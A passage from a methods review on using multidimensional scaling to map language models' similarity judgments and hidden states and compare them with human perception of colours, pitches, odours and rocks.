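Passing the test is weak evidence about the map. Mair and colleagues point out that real data nearly always have some structure and so usually fit better than random numbers. A model that could tell animals from tools but made no other distinctions would pass easily. Dexter and colleagues note that the test also doesn't show whether the number of dimensions is right or whether any particular point is in the right place. *Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding* (Mair, Borg and Rusch, 2016) recommends using permutation tests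 alongside other diagnostics instead of rules of thumb.

One of these diagnostics is each point's share of the stress. Borg gives the example of personal values, ten of which lie roughly on a circle in human data. Religion belongs only partly with these ten and needs a third dimension, so adding it to a flat map raises the stress without improving the map. A researcher who looked only at the total stress might conclude that all the values need three dimensions.

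### Predicting judgments the map has not used

Extra dimensions always help a map fit the judgments used to make it, but they don't always help it predict other judgments. To test this by cross-validation, the researcher hides some cells of the dissimilarity matrix, fits a map to the rest, and measures the distances on the map between the hidden pairs. If those distances correlate well with the hidden dissimilarities, the map generalizes beyond the judgments used to fit it. With too few dimensions, the predictions are poor because the map leaves out real differences. With too many, they get worse because the map has fitted noise.

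Richie and Verheyen tested the method on artificial data with one to seven true dimensions. They added noise to the items' positions separately for each simulated person, averaged the resulting distances, and hid a fifth of the cells at a time. The number of dimensions that best predicted the hidden cells matched the true number across a range of conditions. They also tested the method on judgments from 92 people about 27 drawings of imaginary bugs, which differed in darkness, pincer shape and number of legs. The method correctly gave three dimensions. These tests used ratio scaling, so they do not directly show how well the method works when only the order of the ratings is meaningful.

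A map of everyday concepts often needs more than two dimensions. In *The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures*, Richie, White and colleagues (2020) had 54 students arrange words on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The words came from eight categories, including birds, furniture and professions, with 20 to 30 words in each. The researchers averaged the distances across students. Then, 500 times, they hid a fifth of the distances and predicted them using maps with one to five dimensions. For every category except vehicles, three or more dimensions gave better predictions than two.

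This is surprising because each student had only a flat screen. Richie and colleagues suggest that different students arranged the words by different attributes, so the average preserved more attributes than any single arrangement could. Other people rated the same words in pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings supported more than two dimensions for six categories, and sometimes more dimensions than the arrangements did. For birds, the ratings supported five dimensions and the arrangements supported three. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on how the researcher asks about similarity. The significance tests also somewhat overstate the evidence for individual categories, because the 500 repetitions reused the same matrix and were not independent.

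In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues used 60 adjectives for personality traits, which psychologists already had a standard way to describe in five dimensions, the Big Five. Maps with four and five dimensions predicted the hidden distances almost equally well, with correlations of 0.7659 and 0.7662, and better than maps with any other number from one to eight. Cross-validation therefore narrowed the choice only to these two. After alignment, the dimensions of the five-dimensional map correlated between 0.71 and 0.91 with the Big Five scores, which supports that map independently of stress.

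A two-dimensional map may still be the best way to show such data, but anyone who claims that a model arranges birds as people do should compare the maps in as many dimensions as the judgments support. The number of dimensions can matter even when it is well above three. A later section describes a study of rock images that changed from 8 dimensions to 10.

### Weighing fit against error

Researchers can make Kruskal's criterion of known error precise. *Intersession variability and stress* simulated maps with 10, 16 and 30 points in one to four dimensions, and found that stress rises linearly with the amount of error in the data. The arrangement of the points made little difference. A researcher who knows the error can therefore estimate the stress to expect from a map with the right number of dimensions, and has no reason to add dimensions to bring the stress below that level.

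Lee (2001), in *Determining the dimensionality of multidimensional scaling representations for cognitive modeling*, used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula that adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. If the dissimilarities have normally distributed errors with a known standard deviation s, the formula is, apart from a constant,

BIC = Σ(δ − d)² / s² + k ln N

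where δ is a dissimilarity, d the matching distance on the map, N the number of pairs, and k the number of coordinates. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions with the lowest BIC.

Twenty items form 190 pairs, and each new dimension adds 20 coordinates, so the penalty per dimension is 20 × ln 190, or about 105. Suppose a third dimension reduces the sum of squared errors from 120 to 90. If ratings are typically off by one point (s = 1), the misfit term falls by 30, which is less than the penalty, so the researcher should keep two dimensions. If they are typically off by half a point (s = 0.5), the misfit term falls by 30/0.25, or 120, which is more than the penalty, so the researcher should add the third.

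In Lee's simulations, the method was likely to choose the right number of dimensions if there were many items or if the researcher had a reasonable estimate of the precision of the data. It makes stronger assumptions about the ratings than nonmetric scaling does, because it uses their sizes and assumes a particular kind of error. Richie and Verheyen prefer cross-validation partly because real judgments may not satisfy such assumptions.

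### Checking that the map is stable

A dimension is also doubtful if it depends on one or two items. In a procedure called the jackknife, the researcher leaves out each item in turn, scales the others again, and aligns all the resulting maps. A bootstrap instead redraws the people who gave the answers, with some appearing several times and others not at all. In both cases we can summarise the results as

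stability = 1 − Σ‖Xᵢ − X̄‖² / Σ‖Xᵢ‖²

where the Xᵢ are the aligned maps and X̄ is their average. A value of 1 means that the maps are identical.

Mair and colleagues scaled 16 symptoms of depression in two dimensions. The jackknife gave a stability of 0.998, and 500 bootstrap samples of the patients gave 0.963. Although the overall bootstrap figure was high, the position of one symptom, trouble falling asleep, varied a fair amount from sample to sample. Repeating these checks with a third dimension would show whether the positions along it were equally stable.

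A researcher who has asked a language model about every pair in many different wordings can resample the wordings, as one would resample people in a human study. The result then applies to those wordings and to others like them.

### When a perfect fit means very little

Nonmetric scaling can produce a map that has zero stress but has lost nearly all the information in the judgments. Suppose that a model rates the similarity of four fruits, four vehicles and four professions. The 12 words form 66 pairs, of which 18 are within a category and 48 are between categories. The model makes sensible distinctions both within and between categories. For example, it rates lemon as more similar to lime than to banana, and vehicles as more similar to professions than to fruits. It also rates every pair within a category as more similar than any pair from different categories.

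We can now put all four fruits at one point, all four vehicles at another, and all four professions at a third, with each point one unit from the other two.

| Pairs, in judged order | Number | Distance d | Fitted value d̂ | d − d̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a category | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between categories | 48 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distances are 18 zeros followed by 48 ones, so they never decrease down the list and the stress is zero. It would still be zero if the model had ranked the 18 pairs within categories, or the 48 pairs between them, in any other order. Lemon is as close to banana as it is to lime, and all three categories are equally far apart. Researchers call such a map degenerate.

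The secondary approach to ties does not prevent this, because it still allows equal distances for unequal ratings. A researcher who adds a dimension to reduce the stress may cause the collapse, because four clusters can all be equally far apart in three dimensions but not on a flat map. Stability checks may not detect the collapse, since leaving out one fruit still leaves three points in a triangle. Davison describes a related failure in maps of people's preferences, where the items gather in one clump and the people in another.

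A Shepard diagram, which plots the distance on the map against the dissimilarity for every pair, makes the problem obvious. The fitted line is flat except for a single large step, when it should rise gradually. The researcher can then try a stricter rule, such as interval scaling. This keeps differences between distances in proportion to differences between ratings, so it cannot turn many different ratings into just two distances. A compromise is to require a smooth rising curve (a monotone spline). For the intelligence test in the previous section, Mair and colleagues obtained a stress of 7.0% with a spline, much closer to the interval result than to the ordinal one.

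It also helps to scale each category separately, or add items that lie between the categories. If the model distinguishes only the categories, a tree or a list of clusters may describe its judgments better than any map, as a later section explains.

### A procedure for a model's judgments

Methods that depend on the size of the error need special care with language models. A model set to always produce its most probable answer will usually give the same rating each time it receives the same question, so the spread of its repeated answers is close to zero. The error that matters is the variation across different wordings of the question. For example, the model might rate a pair of words 6 when asked how "similar" they are and 4 when asked how "alike" they are. In the BIC example, underestimating the error by half was enough to turn two dimensions into three, and an estimate near zero would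 justify almost any number.

Cross-validation does not need repeated answers, but it can make a consistent quirk look like structure. For example, one wording may lead the model to give high ratings to every pair that contains a common word. The quirk affects the hidden pairs as well as the others, so an extra dimension may help to predict it. The remedy is to hide some wordings as well as some pairs.

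For a set of model judgments, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Limit the number of dimensions in advance. By the rule of more than four items per dimension, 20 items allow at most four.
2. Ask about each pair in several wordings and with the items in both orders. Estimate the error from how much the answers differ.
3. Scale the average judgments in each allowed number of dimensions, with many random starts, and report the stress of every solution.
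4. Shuffle the judgments and scale them again, at least 500 times for each number of dimensions. If the real map fits no better than the shuffled ones, do not interpret it.
5. Fit maps to some of the pairs and wordings and predict the model's answers for the rest. Choose the fewest dimensions that predict about as well as the best.
6. Inspect the Shepard diagram for large steps, then leave out each item in turn and redraw the wordings to see which points move.
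7. If two numbers of dimensions do about equally well, report both maps, and rely only on conclusions that hold in each.

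## How are similarities obtained from a language model?

A researcher can fill a dissimilarity matrix by asking a language model to judge similarities or by measuring distances between its hidden states. Asking works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are secret. Measuring distances requires access to those internals, but it can be done without asking the model for judgments.

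### Rating pairs

The most direct method is to show the model two items and ask it to rate their similarity with a number. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* gave each model two photographs of rocks and asked, "From 1-9, how visually similar are these two rocks?" The instructions defined 1 as most dissimilar, 5 as moderately similar and 9 as most similar, and told the model to reply with a single number.

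A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 items need 190 ratings, and the 360 rock photographs needed 64,620. A model may answer differently when the order of the two items is reversed, and asking in both orders doubles these numbers to 380 and 129,240. Collecting that many ratings is still easier with a model than with people. In the human data for the same rocks, most pairs had only one or two ratings.

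The most common distortion is uneven use of the scale, such as giving nearly every pair a low number. The question also doesn't specify in what respect the items should be alike. Ku and colleagues call the notion of similarity "ambiguous by design", since the aim is to learn which respects matter to the judge.

### Choosing among several items

A language model can be asked to choose between items instead of rating their similarity on a numerical scale. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) described three objects to ChatGPT-3.5 and asked which was the odd one out, which is equivalent to asking which two are the most similar. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) instead named one item as an anchor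 and asked which of two others was more similar to it.

The third item in a triplet provides the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which may go together when the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. If a researcher asks about every triplet, the similarity of two items is the proportion of triplets containing both in which the model picks the third item as the odd one out. Du and colleagues did this for 48 objects, so each pair appeared with 46 different third items.

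The number of triplets is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, which grows with the cube of n. Twenty items form 1,140 triplets, and the full set of 1,854 objects in the same study forms 1.06 billion. Du and colleagues therefore collected 4.7 million judgments, or 0.44% of the total, and fitted a list of coordinates x to each object so that the probability of keeping i and j together, when k is the third object, was

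P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Here xᵢ·xⱼ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which is large when two objects score highly on the same dimensions. The fitted coordinates also predict the answers to triplets that the language model was not asked about.

Other methods, called ordinal embedding, fit distances to the choices. Studdiford and colleagues used one, and estimated that it needs at least about n × d × log₂(n) random triplets for a map with d dimensions. For their 128 concepts and 30 dimensions this gives about 26,900, and they collected 35,000 from each of 77 models. Rating every pair of the 128 concepts would have taken only 8,128 questions, so using triplets does not always require fewer questions. But with 360 items and three dimensions, the same formula gives about 9,200 triplets, a seventh of the number of pairs. Collecting more than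 the minimum is safer. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used 3,600 human judgments for a three-dimensional map, roughly ten times the number it estimated was necessary.

Choices are also distorted, because the model must choose even when all three items are unrelated. Items drawn at random from a varied set will often be unrelated, and the model's choice may then depend on something trivial, such as their order in the list.

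A longer list of candidates covers more pairs per question. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a cue word with 16 candidates and told them to pick the two most related to it. In the prompt's example, the cue is "dog", the candidates include "banana", "violin", "leash" and "cat", and the right answer is "cat, leash". To compare each of 5,000 nouns with all the others, each model answered 313 questions per noun, or about 1.57 million in total. Rating each pair separately would have taken 12.5 million questions.

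This shortcut loses some detail. The 14 words the model doesn't select count as zero, whether they are fairly close to the cue or unrelated to it, and whether a word is selected also depends on the other words in its list. Schiekiera and colleagues then treated two cues as similar if the model selected the same words for both. Their matrix therefore measures whether words have the same neighbours, which is not quite the same as whether the model would rate them as similar.

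### Free association

The same researchers also gave each model a single cue and asked for the first five words that came to mind. For "dog", the example answer was "bark, leash, pet, animal, cat". They repeated this 126 times per cue, or 630,000 questions per model for the 5,000 nouns. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of items, because each question contains just one item.

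Two cues count as similar if they bring up the same words. This can mislead when a word has two meanings, since "dog" and "tree" could both produce "bark". Very common answers are another problem, because they make unrelated cues look alike. Schiekiera and colleagues reduced their influence by replacing each count with a measure of how much more often the cue and answer occurred together than chance would predict:

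max(0, log [P(cue, answer) / (P(cue) P(answer))])

The remaining difficulty is that many pairs of cues have few or no answers in common, because the roughly 630 associations per cue contained only 22 different words on average. The matrix therefore gives little information about how those pairs differ. An advantage of using associations is that the model is less likely to recognise what the researcher is measuring. The word-pairing test with "Julia" and "Ben" showed that indirect questions can reveal associations that a model has been trained not to state.

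The table compares the number of questions each method requires, using the list length and number of repetitions from Schiekiera and colleagues. For hidden states, it gives the number of texts the model has to process.

| Method | Formula | 20 items | 360 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ratings, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 190 | 64,620 |
| Pairwise ratings, both orders | n(n − 1) | 380 | 129,240 |
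| Odd one out, every triplet | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 1,140 | 7,711,320 |
| Forced choice, 16 candidates | n × (n − 1)/16, with the fraction rounded up | 40 | 8,280 |
| Free association, 126 runs | 126n | 2,520 | 45,360 |
| Hidden states, one text per item | n | 20 | 360 |

### Which distortions nonmetric scaling removes

In the rock study, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave lower ratings than people did. The researchers wrote a second prompt that told the model to use the full range of the scale and to choose 4 or 5 when unsure. Its ratings spread out but still did not follow the human distribution. The ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.92, and their nonmetric maps were nearly identical.

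Nonmetric scaling uses only the order of the ratings, so the map doesn't change if a model rates everything two points too low or crowds its high ratings together. But if the crowding creates ties, scaling cannot recover the order of the tied pairs.

Using the model's probabilities can avoid such ties. For GPT-4o, the researchers retrieved the 20 most probable answers to each question and averaged them, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that for one pair of rocks a model gives a probability of 60% to a rating of 7, 30% to 6 and 10% to 8. For another pair it gives 50% to 7, 45% to 8 and 5% to 6. Both pairs get a 7 if the model answers with its most probable whole number, but their weighted averages are 6.8 and 7.4. The software that ran the other models did not provide probabilities, so the researchers used those models' whole-number answers.

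Besides breaking ties, the weighted average can reverse the order of two pairs. Suppose a model rating the similarity of "mouse" and "keyboard" gives 55% probability to a 2, for the animal, and 45% to an 8, for the device. The most probable rating is 2, but the average is 4.7. A pair that always gets a 4 is therefore more similar than "mouse" and "keyboard" by the most probable rating and less similar by the average. Nonmetric scaling cannot remove this difference in order.

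It also cannot correct for a model using the scale differently for different items. For example, a model may give two animals a 7 and two equally similar tools a 5, and the map will then place the tools too far apart.

### Temperature, wording and missing answers

The temperature setting controls how much a model's answers vary. At 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it computed, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one. In the mouse and keyboard example, repeated answers at temperature 1 would average about 4.7, while those near 0 would almost all be 2. Temperature can therefore change the order of the pairs, although it often makes little difference. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had models rate two varieties of Dutch from 0 to 100 and found that the results at temperatures 1.0 and 0.001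 were highly consistent for most models.

A language model's answers can vary even at a low temperature. Du and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01 and gave ChatGPT-3.5 the same 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each. They estimated that its choices varied so much that even a perfect model of its behaviour could predict only 65% of them.

Small changes in wording can also change a rating or reverse a choice, as *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) points out. That study checks whether three paraphrases of a question produce the same number, and whether models compare two things equally well when asked for the smaller instead of the larger. A researcher collecting similarity judgments could likewise ask both how similar and how different two items are. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used four wordings for each set of choices,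 and randomised the order and labels of the options so that a model's tendency to choose a particular label could not favour one item.

Averaging over wordings works best if the model answers every wording for every pair. If one wording typically produces a rating of 3 and another a 6, a pair with both ratings averages 4.5, but an equally similar pair that lacks the first rating gets a 6. Nonmetric scaling will then treat the second pair as more similar. Ranking the pairs within each wording before combining the results reduces this problem.

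Models fail to give usable answers often enough to matter. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), researchers told models to always respond in the requested format but still lost some ratings, mostly from the small model Gemma-2b and from GPT-5. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues asked models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Four small OpenELM models never gave a valid answer, while most of the others failed on 7% of questions or fewer.

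If a model gives an invalid answer, a researcher can ask again. In the forced-choice experiment, 85% of answers were valid at first and 96% after a reminder of the rules and up to five more attempts. But the later answers came from a different prompt and sometimes a higher temperature, so they may not be comparable with the rest. Refusals are harder to deal with because they may not be random. In Du and colleagues' study, Gemini Pro Vision refused some triplets on the grounds that the images contained sensitive information, and the researchers substituted other images. Scaling can leave out a missing pair, as an earlier section explained, but if a model refuses to compare, say, religions with each other, there will be little basis for placing them on the map.

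With models that reason before answering, the researcher must also decide how much reasoning to allow. The study of Dutch used minimal reasoning and allowed at most 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) per answer, whereas the study of preferences let such models finish reasoning and then read the answer. The first setting may measure a quick association and the second a considered comparison.

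### Distances between hidden states

To compare hidden states, the researcher runs each item through the model, records a list of numbers for it, and computes how alike the lists are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a dissimilarity. The result shows how alike two items are inside the model, whether or not the model would say so.

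The first choice is what text to put around the word. Schiekiera and colleagues compared a short question ("What is the meaning of the word" followed by the noun), the instructions from their two behavioural tasks, and 50 ordinary sentences from the web. They averaged the hidden states from the 50 sentences. Averaging covers many uses of a word but mixes its senses, so the average for "bank" would combine the river and money senses.

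Models often split a word into several fragments, each with its own hidden state. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged these hidden states, while Linhardt and colleagues used only the last one. The last is a natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so it is the first hidden state computed from the whole word.

The similarities also depend on which layer the hidden states come from. The earliest stage mostly reflects the identity of the word fragments, so Schiekiera and colleagues left it out. No single later layer is always best. Linhardt and colleagues measured how often the hidden states at each layer agreed with people about which of two words was closer to a third. In OpenELM-1.1B, agreement rose fairly steadily until the last third of the layers, but in Gemma2-2B it had two separate peaks. The best layer also depends on the context. In Schiekiera and colleagues'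 study, hidden states best matched the model's own forced choices about 30% of the way through the network when the text focused on the word, and about 72% of the way through when they averaged over sentences.

### Why researchers subtract the mean

Hidden states tend to point in much the same direction, crowded into a narrow cone, because they share large components that have little to do with the meaning of any particular word. These components can dominate the cosine. Suppose that a model has only two numbers per word. The first is always 10, and the second is positive for animals and negative for tools:

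| Word | Hidden state | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (10, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Tiger | (10, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Spoon | (10, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Hammer | (10, −4) | (0, −4) |

The original cosine is 0.96 between cat and tiger and 0.98 between cat and spoon, so cat appears more similar to spoon than to tiger. Mean-centring subtracts the mean of the four hidden states, (10, 0), from each of them. The cosine is then 1 between cat and tiger and −1 between cat and spoon. This reverses the order of the pairs, so centring is still needed with nonmetric scaling, which uses only the order of the similarities.

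Centring does not change straight-line distances, so the cat is 2 units from the spoon and 3 from the tiger both before and after. The researcher therefore has to decide whether the direction of a hidden state or its position better reflects similarity. The mean also depends on which items are in the set, which affects the cosines after centring. Adding 20 more tools with the same hidden state as the hammer would change the cosine between cat and spoon from −1 to 1.

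In real models the effect is usually smaller. Linhardt and colleagues found that centring slightly improved agreement with people in most cases. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities between hidden states from several sources, including the model's answers and the hidden states of other models. The predictions accounted for 59% of the variance on average with centring and 50% without it. The part that only the forced choices could explain was small in both cases, at 2.2 percentage points with centring and 0.4 without. A conclusion about whether a model's answers reveal anything particular to that model could therefore easily depend on centring.

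### Too many ways to make a matrix

For a model with 32 layers, four kinds of context, two ways of handling word fragments and the option of centring give 32 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 512 different matrices for the same words. If a researcher tries many of them and reports the one that best matches human judgments, the match will look better than it should.

In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) fed people's descriptions of images to BERT, an early language model, and used whichever of its 13 layers performed best in each case. They also reweighted BERT's numbers to fit human similarity judgments. Before reweighting, BERT's similarities explained 23% of the variance in the human judgments. Afterwards, they explained 69% for the images used in the fitting, but only 46% for held-out images. The held-out figure is the fairer test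 of prediction, but the reweighted similarities are no longer evidence about the model alone, because human judgments helped to shape them.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a match between a model and people always depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measure. A strong match under one assumption may disappear under another. For hidden states, they point to the choice of layer, the handling of word fragments, and how a researcher represents a category (for example, by its name or by the average of its members). For prompts, they point to wording, a tendency to answer yes, and models that ignore the available options.

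Their main remedy is to use several linking hypotheses and check whether the results agree. For a similarity map, that could mean collecting both ratings and triplets, and comparing maps from several wordings and layers. If the same items stay close together throughout, the researcher's choices probably didn't produce the pattern. If a cluster appears at only one layer or with one prompt, the researcher should report it as a finding about that layer or prompt. A researcher who can use only one layer can choose it using some of the items and test it on the others.

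Shah and colleagues also recommend comparing several models and including simple statistical baselines. A baseline can change how impressive a result seems. Studdiford and colleagues found that FastText, an older program that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, matched the human arrangement of concepts notably well, although it was much smaller than any language model they tested.

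## Do maps drawn from models recover human perception and concepts?

Psychologists have long measured how people arrange colours, musical notes and everyday objects. These are good subjects for testing a language model's similarity map because researchers can compare it with a human one.

### Six senses described in text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how alike two colours, sounds or tastes are, from 0 to 1. A first version of the paper appeared in 2023, and all three models are now several generations old.

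The prompts contained only written specifications, such as a frequency in hertz or a colour's hex code. Each prompt gave three example pairs with people's ratings, followed by the pair to rate. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and correlated the averages with human data. The table gives the highest correlation they reported in each domain.

| Domain | Items | Model | Correlation with people |
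|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The human ratings of pitch and consonants were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. The loudness result is less impressive than it looks, because the eight tones differ only in decibels and a program that subtracted one decibel level from the other might do nearly as well.

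Noise in the human ratings limits how high these correlations can go. Marjieh and colleagues compared the average ratings of two halves of the participants and estimated a reliability of 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants. They concluded that GPT-4 performs about as well as people, which is somewhat generous for consonants. Reliability is the expected correlation between two sets of human averages that both contain noise. A noise-free judge that matched the true averages would correlate with the measured ones at the square root of the reliability, 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants. GPT-4 comes close to this limit for pitch but not for consonants.

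Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as especially alike. The models' similarity ratings also fall as two notes get farther apart but jump at exactly 12 semitones, which is one octave. Scaling GPT-3's ratings in three dimensions gave a helix with one turn per octave, a shape psychologists had already found in human data. Before scaling, the researchers replaced each rating with the average for all pairs the same interval apart. This averaging makes the curve regular whatever the model's answers are, so the evidence for a match with human perception is the jump at the octave rather than the regularity of the helix.

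GPT-4's colour similarity ratings produced the familiar colour wheel in two dimensions. To fill out the wheel, the researchers added nine intermediate colours for which they had no human ratings. GPT-4's map of consonants grouped them by where in the mouth a speaker forms them.

A model could produce the colour wheel by converting hex codes into coordinates and calculating distances. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with colour names, such as "electric ultramarine" and "bitter lime", and the correlation with people's similarity judgments fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. When they used words that people associated with each colour, the correlation was 0.53. It was 0.77 when they showed GPT-4 the colours themselves, although these prompts had no examples and the researchers collected only one rating per pair.

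For pitch, a model might look up each frequency in a table of musical notes. The researchers therefore shifted the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone, so that none matched a note exactly. The correlations stayed high, at 0.86 for GPT-3, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-4.

### Colour names in English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the language of the prompt matters, using colour names instead of similarity ratings. GPT-4 chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours, as did 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers. Russian has separate common words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). When prompted in Russian, GPT-4 most often chose *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33. The Russian speakers most often chose *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26.

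The researchers measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 in both, and GPT-3 scored 0.39 and 0.35. English speakers in separate experiments agreed with each other at about 0.74. One of the clearest differences was that GPT-4 usually called 46 of the colours "turquoise", while people usually used that name for only 15.

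Marjieh and colleagues suggest that the language may change how the model represents the colours, or that the model may attach different names to the same representation. Collecting similarity ratings in both languages would help decide between these interpretations, since a change in the representation should also change the map.

GPT-4's colour naming got worse when the researchers replaced hex codes with other standard colour coordinates, but its similarity ratings did not. They suspect that the naming relies on web pages, where hex codes are very common. If so, GPT-4's answers about a colour depend partly on how the question specifies it.

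### Newer tests of colour, taste and smell

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, used the same human data for colour, pitch and taste, but applied multidimensional scaling to the hidden states of four open models instead of asking the models for ratings. The maps from the best layers arranged colours in a circle and pitches in a smooth arc. For taste, the overall shape matched the human map well, but the individual similarities matched less closely. A later section covers how such maps change from layer to layer.

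Models have matched human judgments less closely for smell. In *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 rate the similarity of all 12,720 pairs of 160 odour names. They compared the ratings with a 1985 data set in which panellists scored each smell on 146 descriptors. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with the human data at only 0.33, and smaller Gemma models did worse than larger ones. The correlations may be low partly because similarity ratings and descriptor scores measure somewhat different things. GPT-4o-mini's map of essential oils still separated citrus, floral and woody scents.

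Models that process images also tend to capture the broad arrangement of colours but not the details. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), such models had to pick the colour of a concept from a grid. They often found the right general colour but missed the shade people agree on. Some errors were larger, such as green for wheat, and some models kept choosing the same blue square for unrelated words, including "apple" and "toad".

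Agreement with human judgments is high for pitch and colour but much lower for timbre and smell. This may be because much has been written about the relations between notes and between colours, including exact ratios and standard diagrams, while there is probably less text comparing the sound of a clarinet with that of an oboe, or one odour with another. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

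### Rocks in eight and ten dimensions

Photographs of rocks are a harder test than pure tones because rocks differ in many ways at once. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* used 360 photographs, 12 for each of 30 types of rock. Earlier human ratings of them had given an eight-dimensional map. Seven of its dimensions match attributes that people had rated directly, and the eighth seems to involve shape.

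The researchers applied nonmetric scaling to each model's similarities for all 64,620 pairs and aligned the resulting maps with the human one. Vision-language models from 2024 and 2025 rated the pairs. Two older kinds of image model were also tested: CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and ResNet-50, which learns to label photographs. For these, the researchers measured distances between internal representations. The table gives the correlation between each model's map and the human one along each dimension. The maps have eight dimensions unless stated otherwise.

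| Dimension | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, ten dimensions | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
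| Organization | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Colourfulness | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Shape (probably) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o's similarity ratings of rocks contain information about hue that is lost when they are scaled in only eight dimensions. When the researchers scaled the same ratings in ten dimensions and rotated the result onto the human map, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Someone who saw only the eight-dimensional map might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o hardly considers hue when it compares rocks.

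The rise is too large to be explained by the extra freedom that added dimensions give the alignment. Across 360 rocks, the best-fitting combination of ten random coordinates would correlate with hue at only about 0.17 on average, compared with 0.15 for eight. An attribute's absence from a model's map is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, at least until the researcher has tried a few more dimensions.

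### Predicting how people classify rocks

The researchers then tested whether the maps could predict how people categorized the rocks, rather than how similar they rated them. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. The researchers used the maps to predict how often people put each rock in each category, a total of 1,200 proportions.

The predictions came from the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, one of the rock study's authors, published in 1986. It is an exemplar model, meaning that it assumes people classify a new item by comparing it with the individual examples they remember, and not with a rule or an average. The similarity between two rocks falls with their distance d on the map, as exp(−cd). For each category J, the model adds up the new rock's similarities to all the remembered examples. If we call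 this total S(J), the probability of choosing J is

P(J) = (1 − ε) S(J)^γ / Σ S(K)^γ + ε/M

where the sum runs over all M categories. The parameter c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, γ how strongly people favour the most similar category, and ε how often they guess.

Suppose a new rock is 1 and 2 units from two remembered pieces of granite, and 2 and 3 units from two pieces of obsidian. With c and γ equal to 1 and no guessing, the total similarity is 0.50 for granite and 0.19 for obsidian, so the model predicts that people will answer "granite" 73% of the time. If an error in the map puts the nearer piece of granite 2 units away instead of 1, the prediction drops to 59%.

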